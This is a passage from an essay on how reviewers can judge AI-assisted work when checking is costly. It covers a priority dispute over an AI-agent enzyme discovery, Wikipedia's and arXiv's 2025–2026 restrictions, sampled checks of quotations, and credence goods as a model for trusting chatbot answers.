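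Even with more time, the reviewers could not settle every answer. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the answers wrong and reached a verdict on most of the others. In engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers undecided. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on a correct answer. They labelled each uncertain question with the kind of specialist needed to resolve it, so that those specialists can find it without reading all 2,500 questions.

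### When the best reviewer is a rival

In a very small field, the people able to judge a discovery may be trying to make the same one. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that about 950 Claude agents worked on the search "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes' genes lie near repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Nobody knew what the enzymes did, and no journal had reviewed the report.

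Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He said his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

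According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If so, Claude could have found the system without any help from the Copenhagen team, since both were searching for patterns in viral DNA.

The Copenhagen team hadn't published, so a literature search could not have shown that somebody else had made the discovery earlier. Mestre could show this, but he stood to lose credit for years of work, while Anthropic wanted to show that its agents can make discoveries. Both had reasons to describe the events in their own favour, and each had information that nobody else had.

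An outsider can still use a rival's testimony by asking for evidence that others can check. If the Copenhagen team has dated files describing these enzymes, a biologist from a neighbouring field could compare those files with Anthropic's report, which is much easier than judging from scratch whether the system is new. Researchers who fear such disputes could deposit a sealed, dated description of their results with a third party before publishing.

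The dispute may make the discovery more believable. If the two groups found the same pattern in the DNA independently, each finding confirms the other. But if Claude had learned of the pattern from the Copenhagen team, its report would add no more support than a newspaper article copied from Wikipedia. To find out how much Anthropic's scientists steered the agents, somebody would have to read the records of the search, and expertise in enzymes wouldn't help with that.

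### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Reviewers can save time by rejecting material before anyone studies its content. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete certain AI-written articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. The rule covers pages with signs that nobody reviewed what the model wrote, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Another possible sign is an ISBN with a wrong check digit, the kind of fault that exposed the Bicholim conflict after five years.

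On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors adopted a policy that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Complaints about AI text had been growing for months, and one editor said people "were being overwhelmed". An earlier guideline had covered only new articles that a model wrote from scratch, according to Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review its suggestions and it adds no content. The German Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban, with support from almost two thirds of participating editors, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

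These rules let editors judge how somebody wrote a text instead of whether it is true. This is a reasonable shortcut, because many of the AI-written articles that Wiki Education checked failed verification. But it penalises someone who uses a model to write an article and then verifies every sentence.

From 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how authors should use AI.

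Submissions rose despite the cap, and Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 for October, about 4% more than in September. The total might have risen further without the cap, but the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. If most people submit one, it doesn't affect most of the growth. It also counts papers by submitter, not by author, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

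Avasthi (2026) objects to the whole approach. The limit of two includes submissions that arXiv rejects and is the same in every field. She argues that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its moderators' free time, even though researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. She admits that the flood of papers is a hard problem for a system run by volunteers.

Avasthi is right that a cap treats a careful researcher with three good papers like someone with 30 bad ones. But posting a paper doesn't add much to knowledge if nobody has time to read it. A cap at least makes authors choose which two papers they think are worth a moderator's time, and they know more about their own work than a moderator can learn in a few minutes.

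| Rule | What the reviewer has to decide | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's immediate deletion, 2025 | Whether the page has signs of unreviewed AI text | AI text after somebody has removed the signs |
| Wikipedia's restriction, March 2026 | Whether a model wrote the content | AI text that nobody recognises, and false claims by people |
| arXiv's cap, October 2026 | Nothing, since a program can count | Two bad papers a month from each submitter |

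### Asking authors for proof

Requiring authors to do more of the checking also saves reviewers' time. Wiki Education, for example, asks for a quotation from the source behind each claim. An honest writer with the book open can copy out a sentence in a minute, while a reviewer without the quotation might need an afternoon in a library to find it.

The reviewer still can't be sure the quotations are real, since a model can invent quotations as easily as titles. But the reviewer can look up a few at random. If a writer had invented half of the quotations, checking five would turn up at least one fake 97% of the time. If the writer had invented a tenth of them, it would do so 41% of the time. If one false quotation is enough to get the whole article removed, inventing them isn't worth the risk, even when nobody checks them all.

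arXiv has moved some of the burden further away. For review articles and position papers in computer science, it now relies on journals and conferences to have reviewed the work already, as The Decoder reports. That spares arXiv's moderators, but the journals' reviewers are also volunteers with little time, and invented references often get past them.

Such rules burden honest newcomers most. They don't know what proof a reviewer expects, and Wikipedia's editors have mistaken many of their genuine articles for hoaxes. Suppose 100 newcomers each want to write an article and five of them mean to deceive. If a demand for quotations puts off a fifth of the honest ones, the encyclopedia loses 19 good articles to keep out at most five bad ones.

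A uniform standard of proof would most discourage articles on niche subjects, which are the ones an encyclopedia lacks. A writer on a famous subject can link to a dozen free pages, but someone writing about a small town's history may have only a borrowed book, or sources in a language the reviewer can't read.

Reviewers could reduce this burden by asking a newcomer for proof of two or three central claims and helping with the rest. They shouldn't exempt people with a good record, because reviewers trusted Legolas2186 and Zhemao for their good records. Occasional random checks of experienced writers take little time, and they don't imply suspicion of anyone if everyone is subject to them.

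### Are AI answers credence goods?

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it, and can learn whether a tin of tuna tastes good by eating it. But a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and has to take the surgeon's word for it or pay someone else to find out.

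Many AI answers on niche subjects fit this description. Someone who asks who governed Goa in 1640 and puts the name in an essay may never find out if it's wrong. But users can test some of the same chatbot's other answers. They can run a short program to see whether it works, or use a proof checker to verify a formal proof before relying on it. Users may therefore come to trust a chatbot because of the answers they can test, and then trust it on subjects where they can't test its answers.

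The comparison is weaker for motives. A garage that both diagnoses and repairs cars can earn more by inventing faults, and the mechanic knows whether a part was broken. A chatbot developer gains nothing from a particular false answer about Goa and usually doesn't know that it is false. Fines or a duty of honesty can make a mechanic reveal what he knows. If neither the developer's staff nor its model has the correct fact, these measures can't produce it, but they could still give the developer a reason to train the model to answer "I don't know" or to pay for more checks.

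Some remedies for credence goods also apply to AI oversight. A car owner can have one garage diagnose a fault and another repair it, so the first gains nothing from a false diagnosis. Developers can likewise pay reviewers who don't benefit when a model looks good. Methods that use AI critics or debate are partly based on the same idea, since they separate whoever gives an answer from whoever looks for its faults.

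An auditor can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by slipping a few known falsehoods into the pages they receive. Researchers who study dishonest garages sometimes do something similar by bringing in a car whose condition they already know. If reviewers catch six out of ten planted errors, and those are about as hard to spot as real ones, they are probably missing around 40% of the real errors too. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, and the auditor must remove every planted error afterwards, which Gregory Kohs didn't manage to do on Wikipedia.

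An expert's check of an AI answer is also easier to reuse than a mechanic's inspection of a car, which reveals little about the next car. Once a historian establishes who governed Goa in 1640, the question is settled for everyone who asks later. That benefit is lost if the correction stays in a private chat or a company's training records. If the historian publishes the answer with its source, other people and chatbots can find it, and no other expert has to research the same question.
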